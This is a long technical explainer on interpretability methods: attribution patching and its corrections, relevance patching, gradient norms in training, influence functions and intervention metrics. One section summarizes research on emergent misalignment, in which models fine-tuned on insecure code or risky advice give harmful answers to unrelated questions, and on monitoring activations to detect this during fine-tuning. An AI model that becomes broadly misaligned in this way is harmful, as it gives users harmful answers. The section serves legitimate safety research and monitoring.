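The raw gradient is a poor measure of importance because it doesn't account for how much the activation changes. Suppose M = 100a₁ + a₂, and a₁ differs by 0.001 between two prompts while a₂ differs by 3. The gradients are 100 and 1, but the effects are 0.1 and 3. Gradient times activation accounts for size, but it compares the activation with zero, which is as arbitrary a baseline here as in an ablation. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference in activation between two prompts, so activations that are the same in both contribute nothing.

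The main advantage of attribution patching is speed. One forward pass on each prompt records a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Each estimate then takes one multiplication of two vectors. Activation patching needs another run for each component, which is practical for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small but not for the 32,491 connections between its components. Over 100 prompts, patching each connection would take more than 3 million runs. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that gradients scored all the connections in 1.6 seconds on one GPU.

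### Why a straight line can miss

Attribution patching assumes that M keeps changing at its initial rate. A Taylor expansion shows what this leaves out:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian of M with respect to the activation, so the second term measures how much the slope changes in the direction of the patch. The remainder grows with the cube of the size of δ.

Suppose M(a) = a − a², and a moves from 0 to 1. The slope at 0 is 1, so attribution patching predicts an increase of 1. But M(0) and M(1) are both 0, so the true effect is 0. The second derivative is −2, so the second-order term is ½ × (−2) × 1² = −1. Adding it to the prediction gives exactly 0, because M is quadratic and has no higher-order terms. Integrated gradients also gives 0, because the slope at a is 1 − 2a, which averages 0 over the path.

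A more common problem is saturation, where the output has levelled off and its gradient is close to zero. Let M be the logistic function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and let a move from 6 to −6. The output falls by 0.995, but attribution patching uses the gradient at 6 and predicts a fall of only 0.030. Adding the second-order term raises the prediction to 0.206, which is still far too small. The second-order term can also make an overestimate worse. When a moves from −1.2 to 4.8, M rises by 0.76, but the gradient alone gives an estimate of 1.07, and adding the second-order term increases it to 2.79.

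The remedy is to take several smaller steps. Dividing the move from 6 to −6 into five steps, each with its own gradient and second-order term, gives a predicted fall of 0.991. Integrated gradients also takes several steps, but uses only the gradient at each one.

### Testing the correction on language models

Zhang and Wang applied the second-order correction to models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. A full Hessian would be too large to compute, but the correction needs only the product Hδ, which a second backward pass computes by differentiating g·δ. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. They replaced one token with a random one in the factual prompts and swapped names in the Mary and John prompts.

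| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Mary and John | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

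On Llama 3.1 8B, the five-step correction cut the error by 82 percent for the Mary and John task but by only 8 percent for facts. On Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to activation changes that were too large for a second-order approximation, as in the overshoot above.

Curvature can't explain all of the remaining error. When integrated gradients moves one head at a time, the fundamental theorem of calculus implies that its estimate approaches the true effect as the number of steps grows. On Pythia-410M, however, its error rose from 17.3 percent with 10 steps to 18.5 percent with 35. The rest of the error may come from numerical precision or from a difference between the path and the intervention, but Zhang and Wang do not identify the source.

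For finding circuits, the ranking of components matters more than their exact scores. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching placed 25 of the 26 heads with the largest patching effects in its own top 26. It missed a layer 4 head with the seventh-largest effect, ranking it 27th because it estimated the effect at 0.174 when the true value was 0.765. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, which brought all 26 heads into the top 26.

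Attribution patching was less successful at finding the heads GPT-2 small uses to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. On average, its top five heads overlapped with activation patching's top five by 70 percent, and its top 20 by only 49 percent. The five-step correction raised these figures to 83 and 54 percent. These figures measure agreement with activation patching, which may itself rank some heads wrongly.

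### Does the error arise at the component or after it?

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the network's response after the patched component, and that correcting for the component's own nonlinearity therefore cannot work. For MLP neurons, they compared the curvature of M with f″, the curvature of the neuron's activation function f. The curvature of M was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. When they used ½f″δ² as a correction, the error exceeded 750 percent.

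But f″ alone is the wrong quantity to compare. If z is the neuron's input and N is the rest of the network, so that M = N(f(z)), the chain rule gives

M″ = N′ × f″ + N″ × (f′)²

The first part is the neuron's own curvature, f″, multiplied by N′, the effect of its output on the score. Two neurons with the same f″ can have very different N′, so a low correlation between M″ and f″ does not show that the first part is small. The failed correction also left out N′.

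The same experiments suggest that the neuron's own curvature matters a great deal. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2 percent when the researchers patched neurons before the activation function f and 4.3 percent when they patched them after it. In Pythia-2.8B, the errors were 35.4 and 6.2 percent. A patch after f still passes through the rest of the network, so most of the error from patching before f probably comes from f itself. Attention heads differ because their output enters the residual stream through a linear transformation, so any curvature must come from later in the network.

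### A warning score that already contains the correction

To find untrustworthy estimates, Zhang and Wang divide the second-order term by the attribution patching estimate:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| ÷ (2 × |g·δ|)

A high score means the estimate is unreliable, despite the score's name. In the example of a − a², the score is 2 ÷ 2 = 1, so the omitted term is as large as the estimate. The missed head in layer 4 had a score of 1.32.

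Zhang and Wang used the score to detect estimates with a relative error above 50 percent in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 percent of components and caught 89 percent of the bad estimates, but only 36 percent of the flagged estimates were bad. These figures imply that about 16 percent of all estimates were bad, compared with about 3 percent of the unflagged ones. The score is therefore more reliable for ruling out bad estimates than for identifying them.

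They propose to save computation by correcting only the flagged components. But the score contains δᵀHδ, so anyone who has calculated the score can add the one-step correction with almost no extra computation. The score is more useful for choosing which components should get a multi-step correction or an actual patch.

### Moving one component or all of them

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same approximation to connections. It multiplies the change in one component's output by the gradient at the input of another. EAP-IG adds integrated gradients to reduce the effect of saturation. It runs each integration step on the whole model instead of one component at a time, so the compute it needs depends on the number of steps and not on the number of connections. Zhang and Wang estimate that computing integrated gradients separately for each head in Llama 3.1 8B would take about 25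 GPU-days per task.

Moving all the components together changes what their scores mean. Suppose M = ab, and both a and b go from 0 to 1. Replacing either one alone has no effect, because the other is still 0. When both move together, the gradient with respect to a is b, which rises steadily from 0 to 1, so a gets a score of ½. By symmetry, b does too. These scores divide the credit for the joint change sensibly, but neither matches the effect of patching a, b or both.

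The second-order correction can have the same problem. Zhang and Wang describe a shortcut that calculates Hδ once for all components and then takes each component's share. In the example, this share is ½ for both a and b, although the correct value for separate patches is 0. The shortcut matters because, by their count, a five-step correction for one head takes ten backward passes, as many as ten-step integrated gradients. The correction's advantage on large models therefore seems to depend on handling many heads together. The correction still reduced the measured errors in most of their tests, so interactions between components probably did not dominate there. The five-step version also outperformed EAP-IG in five of six settings on MIB, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods.

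### Cancellation and softmax redistribution

When a component has opposing effects that nearly cancel, a small error in a gradient estimate can give its total effect the wrong sign. Suppose a head raises M by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.8 through a later head, for a total effect of 0.2. If the estimate of the second effect is 5 percent too large, the estimated total is 5 − 5.04 = −0.04. Models that compensate for damage are likely to have many such pairs of effects. Averaging signed scores over prompts can also cancel effects, even with exact patching. A head that adds 1 on half the prompts and subtracts 1 on the others gets an average of 0.

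In an attention layer, softmax redistribution can also hide a contribution. Lowering the score of one token raises the attention weights of the others. If v(i) is what token i contributes and o is the head's output, the gradient with respect to the score of token i is

∂o/∂s(i) = A(i) × (v(i) − o)

Suppose two tokens each contribute 1 and have weights of 0.495, while a third contributes 0 and has a weight of 0.01. The output is 0.99, and the gradient for each of the first two tokens is only 0.495 × 0.01 ≈ 0.005. The gradient is small because if either token loses attention, most of it goes to the other, but the output falls to 0 if both lose all their attention.

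Researchers have proposed separate fixes for these problems. AtP* (Kramár and colleagues, 2024) treats the attention softmax separately when estimating the effects of queries and keys, where saturation is especially a problem. It also drops some contributions from the backward pass to reduce the harm from cancellation. GIM, by Edin and colleagues, removes the part of the softmax gradient that reflects redistribution. In the example, removing −o from the formula would give each of the two tokens a score of 0.495.

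Zhang and Wang compared both methods with activation patching, using their own version of AtP* because there was no official code. Across 20 prompts, the median error for heads in Pythia-410M was 4.4 percent with attribution patching, 2.9 percent with AtP*, 2.6 percent with GIM and 1.0 percent with the second-order correction. But on the five components with the largest effects, GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 tasks. The softmax example suggests a reason. Removing only one of two redundant tokens has little effect, so a method that credits both will disagree with single patches even if it describes their joint importance better.

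### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score backwards and divides it among the inputs of each layer according to fixed rules (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, *RelP*, 2025). A component with coefficient ρ gets the score ρ·δ. One rule treats the scale in LayerNorm as a constant. Another writes the activation function as x × Φ(x) and treats Φ(x), the share of the input that gets through, as a constant. These rules change only the backward pass, so RelP still needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

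Holding the length constant can make the gradient's prediction more accurate. For example, suppose a simplified LayerNorm divides a vector by its length, and M is the second coordinate of the result minus the first. Replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1) changes M from −1 to 1, an effect of 2. The ordinary gradient at (1, 0) predicts an effect of only 1, because dividing by the length cancels any small change to the first coordinate. With the length held constant, the prediction is 2, which is exact here because both vectors have the same length.

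Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with activation patching on 100 prompts of the Mary and John type. The table gives correlations for four of their eight models, with attribution patching first and RelP second in each cell.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
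| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

RelP's advantage over attribution patching is large for MLPs and the residual stream. Attribution patching is accurate for attention outputs in most of the models, and in GPT-2 small it is slightly better than RelP for these outputs. Zhang and Wang found a similar pattern with a different measure. In GPT-2 small, the median error of attribution patching was 5 percent for attention heads and 42 percent for the residual stream.

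A correlation can hide errors of scale, since estimates that are all double the true effects still correlate perfectly with them. A few extreme components can also determine the correlation. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP acts as an extension of the embedding, and attribution patching is especially unreliable there, which may account for much of the low correlation of 0.195. RelP is still a weak substitute for patching in the largest model, where its correlation is 0.622, so it explains only 39 percent of the variance in MLP effects.

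RelP treats some varying quantities as constant, so unlike attribution patching, it doesn't become exact as the change in activation shrinks. The best evidence for it is therefore its agreement with interventions, which was tested mostly on one task with three sentence templates. In a separate test on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients, with less computation.

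### When the circuit fails or changes with the input

Good scores for single components do not guarantee that the highest-scoring components form a working circuit. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven models close brackets in short lines of code, such as one that begins "print(str(str(819". They report that edge attribution patching did not produce reasonably faithful circuits, so they used activation patching of attention heads instead and kept all the MLPs in the circuit.

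This result is a reason for caution about the method, but it doesn't show what went wrong. The researchers describe the attempt as preliminary and give no scores for it. They also changed two things at once, and one of those changes, keeping every MLP, itself makes a faithful circuit easier to find. Some of these behaviours may have no small circuit. If we count a head separately at each position, CodeLlama-7B needed only 5 heads to reach a faithfulness of 0.97 on lines that need three closing brackets, while GPT-2 Large needed 6,748 to reach 0.95. A method that looks for a few important connections could fail on GPT-2 Large even if its estimates were perfect.

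Rai and colleagues also show that amplifying a component does not always help, even when replacing it changes the model's output. GPT-2 Medium never closed four brackets correctly until they amplified ten heads that directly promoted the right token, after which it succeeded almost every time. When they also amplified five heads that activation patching had identified at earlier positions, accuracy fell to 4 percent. Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing a component, so a high score is not evidence of what amplifying it will do.

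The ranking can also vary with the inputs. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scored more than 79,000 connections in Gemma 2 2B on 64 kinds of addition problem that differed in how many digits each number had. The problems fell into about five groups when a rank correlation of 0.6 was the threshold for similarity. Those with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number. Accuracy differed along similar lines, and swapping the lengths of the two numbers sometimes changed it by more than 20 percentage points.

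Sun concludes that the model uses different circuits for different problems and has not fully learned that a + b equals b + a. The match with accuracy supports this, but noise could account for some of the variation. A rank correlation gives every connection equal weight, and if most of the 79,000 have almost no effect, their order is largely random. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could split the prompts for one kind of problem in half, score each half, and use the agreement between the halves as a baseline. Sun made a similar comparison between random subsets of the data for a sports task, and found that the rankings agreed more when the model wrote out its reasoning. These subsets contain the same kinds of question, so differences between them mostly reflect sampling, as Sun acknowledges.

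Zhang and Wang also cite Méloux and colleagues, who found in 2026 that EAP-IG's results are unstable when prompts or settings change. Zhang and Wang's estimate of how much the second-order correction helps stabilized after 10 to 15 prompts, but that estimate averages over many components. The position of a single head near the edge of a circuit could take many more prompts to stabilize.

### From a gradient score to an intervention

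A gradient score is enough to decide what to test next when there are too many components to patch, the two prompts differ in a small and natural way, and an occasional false positive does little harm. Gradient scores work best for attention heads. For MLPs and the residual stream, RelP or a multi-step correction is a safer first pass. In a small model, researchers can skip the gradient score and patch every head, which takes only 144 runs per prompt in GPT-2 small.

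After estimating a component's effect with gradients, researchers need to intervene on it before claiming that it causes a behaviour. They also need to intervene on components close to the cutoff and those with a high reliability score, because errors there are most likely to change which components are included in the circuit. The intervention should use the same prompts and output score as the estimate, or a disagreement between them could have several causes.

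Testing only the top-scoring components catches false alarms but misses important components that scored low. If a researcher had kept the top 20 heads by attribution patching on the Mary and John task and patched only those, they would have missed the important head in layer 4. Patching a random sample of the low-scoring components can reveal such omissions. If none of 100 has a large effect, the researcher can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 percent of the low scorers do. Guided-AP, a later method from Zhang, Zheng and Wang, uses a small number of exact patches to estimate the estimator's systematic errors and correct the remaining scores.

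Components that back each other up can all score low, even when the behaviour depends on them as a group. To show that the behaviour doesn't depend on the low-scoring components at all, a researcher has to replace all of them in the same run and check whether the behaviour persists.

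## What do gradients reveal during training?

Training already computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every parameter, so recording the size of these gradients takes little extra work. Gradients show how the current training data is changing the model. Researchers use them to check whether a network can learn at all, to look for sudden internal changes, and to trace a behaviour back to the training examples that produced it.

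### How gradients pass through the layers

The backward pass starts at the loss and multiplies derivatives layer by layer. For a network with n layers,

∂L/∂h₀ = ∂L/∂hₙ × ∂hₙ/∂hₙ₋₁ × … × ∂h₁/∂h₀

Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a matrix at each layer, but treating each matrix as a single number shows how the gradient can become too small or too large. Over 50 layers, a factor of 0.9 per layer leaves about 0.005 of the gradient, so the early layers hardly learn. A factor of 1.1 multiplies the gradient by about 117, and a single update can ruin the model.

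In a transformer, each block adds its output F(h) to the residual stream, so backpropagation multiplies the gradient by 1 + F′ at each layer instead of F′. If F′ is 0.01 in every layer, the gradient grows by a factor of 1.64 over 50 layers, whereas without the addition it would shrink to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of its original size. Expanding the product of these 1 + F′ factors gives a term equal to 1, which is the direct path from the loss to the first layer. The other terms can still cancel it or add to it. If F′ is −0.1 in every layer, the gradient shrinks to 0.005 of its original size over 50 layers.

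To see where training is going wrong, developers compare the gradient norms of different layers. If the norms are near zero in early layers and normal in later ones, the gradient is vanishing. A sudden rise is a warning of instability. For a weight matrix W that turns an input h into s = Wh, the norm for one token is

‖∂L/∂W‖ = ‖∂L/∂s‖ × ‖h‖

A layer can have a large gradient just because its input is large, even if the loss barely depends on its output. The gradient norm also reduces millions of numbers to one, so a layer learning to copy names may have the same norm as a layer learning to close brackets. Researchers therefore can't use the norm to identify which mechanism a layer is learning.

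Researchers can learn more about where a network does a computation by controlling its gradients. Gradient routing (Cloud et al., 2024) updates only chosen parameters for a chosen concept. This confines the computation to a known part of the network, which researchers can later switch off.

### Why the norm tracks change

Near a minimum, the gradient of the average loss is small whatever mechanism the network uses, so fully trained Clock and Pizza networks would both have gradient norms near zero.

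The gradient norm can be as small before a mechanism forms as after. In the toy model where three operations depend on one another, if all three have strength x, the gradient for each is (1 − x³) × x². It is 0.01 when x is 0.1, peaks at 0.33 when x is about 0.74, and returns to 0 when x is 1. A peak marks when the loss is most sensitive to the parameters, but a low value doesn't show whether the mechanism is missing or complete.

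The norm also depends on training settings. At each step, the training algorithm estimates the gradient from a batch of B examples, and for randomly drawn examples the expected squared norm is

‖g‖² + V/B

where g is the gradient over all the data and V is the total variance of the single-example gradients. If ‖g‖ is 0.1 and V is 16, the typical norm is about 1.0 with 16 examples per batch and 0.14 with 1,600, though the model is the same. The learning rate matters because larger steps keep the parameters bouncing further from the bottom of a valley, where the slope is steeper. A scheduled cut in the learning rate can therefore lower the norm without any new mechanism.

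### Emergent misalignment in a one-direction adapter

The best evidence that a gradient peak can accompany an internal change comes from emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in a minimal form in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In the smallest version, which has rank 1, the adapted layer computes

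output = Wh + α × (a·h) × b

where α is a fixed scale and training adjusts only the vectors a and b. The adapter reads one number from the activation, a·h, and writes along one direction, b. With only one such adapter, everything the model learns in fine-tuning has to pass through b, which makes it easy to follow.

Turner and colleagues measured how sharply the direction turns at step t by taking the cosine between b(t − 5) − b(t) and b(t + 5) − b(t). A straight path gives −1, a right-angled turn 0 and a complete reversal +1. They reported a sudden rotation and a peak in the gradient norm, and linked both to a sharp transition from aligned to misaligned behaviour.

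The behaviour may change well after the gradient norm peaks. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026), a speculative paper, cites Arnold and Lörch as finding this delay. One possible reason is that the adapter's effect depends on the length of b as well as its direction. Suppose the probability of a harmful answer is σ(s − 6), where s grows with the length of b. Raising s from 0 to 3 increases the probability only from 0.2 to 4.7 percent, but raising it to 9 increases it to 95 percent. The direction could therefore settle long before the behaviour is visible.

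Another possible reason is that the gradient comes from the loss on the narrow task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports results from checkpoints saved every 5 steps over 40 steps of fine-tuning on insecure code. In the runs that became misaligned, an average of 93 percent of task learning happened before broad misalignment appeared. An early gradient peak might therefore show when the model learns the task itself.

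*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a partial replication, did not find the same signature. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another language model grade them. The model became misaligned. The direction in the rank-1 adapter turned suddenly around step 200 of the first phase, but they saw no match with the misalignment scores, and later phases had many peaks and troughs. The gradient norm had three clear spikes. They consider the one near step 200 spurious, and the other two occurred where they switched the training data.

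This is weaker evidence against the original result than it first appears, because the gradient norms and misalignment scores come from a rank-32 adapter, while the rotation comes from a rank-1 adapter. Two different runs need not change at the same step. Still, the oscillations in the later phases show that rotation alone is not a reliable sign of misalignment.

Rao and colleagues also found lower gradient norms during the safe phases and suggest that the model might be resisting misalignment. But their original safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. If this run used those answers, averaging the loss over more tokens could have lowered the norms by reducing gradient noise. They had already misread one result because of the length difference. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model permanently, but after they matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

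Results from a rank-1 adapter may not hold for larger ones. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, a 2026 study of Qwen2.5, reports that broad misalignment fell almost to zero as the rank rose from 1 to 64, while the model wrote more insecure code. The paper suggests that a small adapter reuses an existing "misalignment persona" direction because it lacks the capacity to learn the narrow task separately. Rao and colleagues still found broad misalignment at rank 32 with financial advice, so the effect of rank must depend on the data or other settings.

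### Following the same change with other measurements

Activations give a more specific signal than the gradient norm, because researchers can choose directions that relate to the behaviour. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, defined seven directions for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They found each one by subtracting a model's average activation under prompts that opposed the trait from its average under prompts that encouraged it. Every 10 training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction:

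Δs = (h̄(now) − h̄(before fine-tuning)) · d

They then trained a separate predictor to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if its rate was above 6 percent. On 468 checkpoints from datasets not used to train it, the predictor missed 1.8 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0 percent of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised an alarm at or before the checkpoint where the measured rate crossed the threshold.

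The false-alarm rate partly reflects the test data, since most of the safe checkpoints came from one dataset that failed to cause misalignment in these models. Nghiem and colleagues also ran a matched comparison, in which harmless fine-tuning moved the activations substantially. The full set of seven numbers still distinguished harmless from harmful fine-tuning, but the size of the movement alone can be ambiguous. Two Llama runs moved equally far along the main direction of change, yet one gave misaligned answers 4.0 percent of the time and the other 29.2 percent. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the size of the movement levelled off within 10 steps.

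Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a lower loss on the harmful training data usually went with more misalignment elsewhere. They tried several learning-rate schedules and found no run with much better alignment at a similar or lower loss. But loss also falls when a model trains on harmless data, so it indicates the extent of misalignment only if the researcher already knows that the data causes misalignment.

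The behavioural change may happen in several stages. *Emergent Misalignment*, which tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at every checkpoint, reports that hallucination rose early in medical fine-tuning, before other misaligned behaviour. When the transition appears to occur therefore depends on which behaviour the researcher measures.

### From a behaviour to its training examples

Averaging the gradient over the training data discards information about individual examples. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, the training examples are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on an example z is ½(θ − z)². The average loss is lowest at θ = 3, where the gradients for the three examples are 2, 1 and −3. These average to zero, although a small gradient descent step on any one example would still move θ toward that example.

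Influence functions use these individual gradients to estimate how a model would change if one training example had more or less weight. Give example z a small extra weight ε. At the new minimum, the total gradient must again be zero:

∇L(θ) + ε∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0

where L is the average loss and ℓ(z, θ) is the loss on z. If the parameters move by a small Δθ, the first gradient changes by about HΔθ, where H is the Hessian of the average loss. Solving for Δθ gives −εH⁻¹∇ℓ(z), so the rate of change of any score M is

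influence of z on M = −∇M · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

M is usually the loss on a particular output. Removing one of n examples corresponds to ε = −1/n. In the example above, H is 1, so the estimated shift from removing the number 6 is −1, which moves θ from 3 to 2. The true new minimum is 1.5. For this loss, the estimated shift is always (n − 1)/n of the true shift, so the error would be tiny with thousands of examples.

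For neural networks the number of examples is rarely the main difficulty. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that H is invertible. Developers usually stop before convergence, and H often has eigenvalues that are zero or negative. Bae and colleagues therefore proposed in 2022 a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response. It asks which parameters best account for the extra weight on z while staying close to the original parameters and the original predictions. The formula becomes

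−∇M · (G + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

where G, the Gauss–Newton matrix, approximates the curvature and has no negative eigenvalues. Adding λ, a positive number, makes the sum invertible. The choice of λ can matter a great deal. If both gradients have a component of 1 along a direction with curvature 0.01, that direction contributes 100 to the size of the score without λ and only 9.1 with λ = 0.1. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) accordingly treats influence as a response to extra weight on a sentence, without taking it as a direct prediction of what would happen if someone retrained the model without that sentence.

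### Approximations for language models

G has one row and one column per parameter, so for a language model it is too large to store or invert. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) ignores curvature between layers and replaces each layer's block of G with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's input activations and one for the gradients at its output. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, this takes about 10 million numbers instead of 5.6 trillion. The saving depends on treating activations and gradients as statistically independent, which they generally aren't.

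Gradient similarity, a simpler method, ignores curvature and compares the two gradients directly. TrackStar, another method, estimates the curvature from correlations among compressed gradients. TracIn follows the training run instead and adds up, over saved checkpoints,

η × ∇ℓ(test) · ∇ℓ(z)

where η is the learning rate. If the product of the two gradients is 2 and η is 0.01, one update on z should lower the test loss by about 0.02. TracIn doesn't require a minimum or an inverse, but it misses whatever happened between checkpoints.

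*First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) reports that gradients from middle attention layers often gave more reliable influence estimates than gradients from the first embedding layers, which earlier work had favoured.

### How accurate are influence scores?

A common test of influence scores retrains the model on many random parts of its data. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 versions of GPT-2, each trained on a random half of the training blocks. For each version, it adds up the influence scores of the blocks in that half to predict the loss on a new passage. The linear datamodelling score measures how closely the predicted ranking of the 100 versions matches the actual ranking. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) explains that this score assumes the effects of individual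 examples add up. If two documents contain the same fact, removing either one may have no effect while removing both erases the fact, which the sum of their separate effects cannot predict.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the training examples with the highest influence scores are ones the model learned from. They chose four grammatical patterns and a set of facts, removed the training sentences that contained each one, and trained GPT-2-style models with and without those sentences. They kept only the test items that the model trained on the full data got right and the model trained on the filtered data got wrong. For each item, they ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than an incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten came from the removed set.

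| Property | Highest share of the top ten from the removed set |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (quantifiers after "there") | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC was the most consistent method, and gradient similarity was the weakest. But BM25, a standard search method that matches words and uses no gradients, found the right sentences for reflexives every time. It did as well as the best influence method on word order in questions and worse on everything else.

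A highly ranked sentence outside the removed set may still be a correct result. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts, it is also unclear which sentences should count as correct. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points, so the models could often learn a fact from other text. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, and 19 percent mentioned both. Some were very short phrases, such as a city and a date, which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to scaling every gradient to the same length. They trained each model with one random seed, although the effect of removing an example can vary considerably between training runs.

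An influence score links a behaviour to training data but does not identify the mechanism between them. Kowal and colleagues partly addressed this in 2026 by replacing the loss in M with a measure of a concept inside the model, such as the strength of a sparse autoencoder feature. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, this finds examples of the trait more directly, while the usual loss tends to select text on the question's general subject. To confirm that those examples produced the feature, a researcher would have to train the model without them and check whether the feature still forms.

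## Which output score should be read after an intervention?

After an ablation or a patch, researchers usually summarize the change in the model's output with one number. Loss is an obvious candidate because it measures how well the modified model predicts text, but other scores can lead to a different conclusion about the same experiment.

### One ablation, four scores

Suppose a model can complete the prompt about Mary and John with "Mary", "John" or "them", and gives these options logits of 5, 2 and 3. Ablating one attention head changes them to 4, 1 and 3.

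| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, "Mary" minus "John" | 3 | 3 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Cross-entropy loss, if "Mary" is correct | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| KL divergence from the original output | 0 | 0.065 |

The logit difference stays at 3 because the head had raised the logits of the correct and wrong names by the same amount. The probability of "Mary" falls because the logit of "them" is now higher relative to that of "Mary".

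The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the two scores always rank interventions in the same order on a single prompt, but their averages over many prompts can rank them differently. A fall in probability from 0.02 to 0.01 adds as much to the loss as a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 (0.69 nats in each case), although the second fall is 30 times larger.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output before and after the intervention:

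KL = Σ p(i) ln(p(i) ÷ q(i))

Here p(i) is the original probability of option i and q(i) is its new probability. The KL divergence is 0 only if none of the probabilities have changed, and it doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If an ablation raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.9 in a choice between two options, the loss improves from 0.69 to 0.11, but the KL divergence is 0.51. A researcher who wants to explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes should count that as a large change.

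The logit difference shows whether the head helps the model distinguish between the two names, and the probability shows whether it makes "Mary" more likely among all the options. The loss shows how much the head contributes to predicting the text, and the KL divergence shows how much the output has changed overall.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for finding circuits because it excludes heads that promote names in general. However, its usefulness depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks. If the ablation had also raised the logit of "them" to 9, the model would no longer answer "Mary", but the logit difference would still be 3.

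Some behaviours have no natural wrong answer to compare with the right one. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) studied how GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model, reproduces Wikipedia passages from its training data. To find what makes the model start a memorised passage, they could compare the logit of the memorised next token with that of the token the model would otherwise choose. To find what keeps it going, they compared prompts whose texts had already diverged. The next tokens in those prompts aren't alternative continuations of the same text, so the researchers used only the logit of the memorised token.

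A single logit is harder to interpret because adding 2 to every logit raises it by 2 but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Lasy and colleagues compared logits only at the same step of the same samples, but an intervention can shift all the logits at that step by the same amount. In some of their experiments, they also measured the log-probability, which such a shift doesn't affect.

### How the score changes which heads appear to matter

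Zhang and Nanda tested several scores on GPT-2 small by patching one head at a time on the Mary and John task. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The table shows how many heads they detected from two groups in the known circuit. The negative name movers are heads that lower the logit of the correct name.

| Corruption | Score | S-inhibition heads | Negative name movers |
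|---|---|---|---|
| Name swap | Probability | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Name swap | Logit difference | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Name swap | KL divergence | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Random noise | Probability | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Random noise | Logit difference | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Random noise | KL divergence | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

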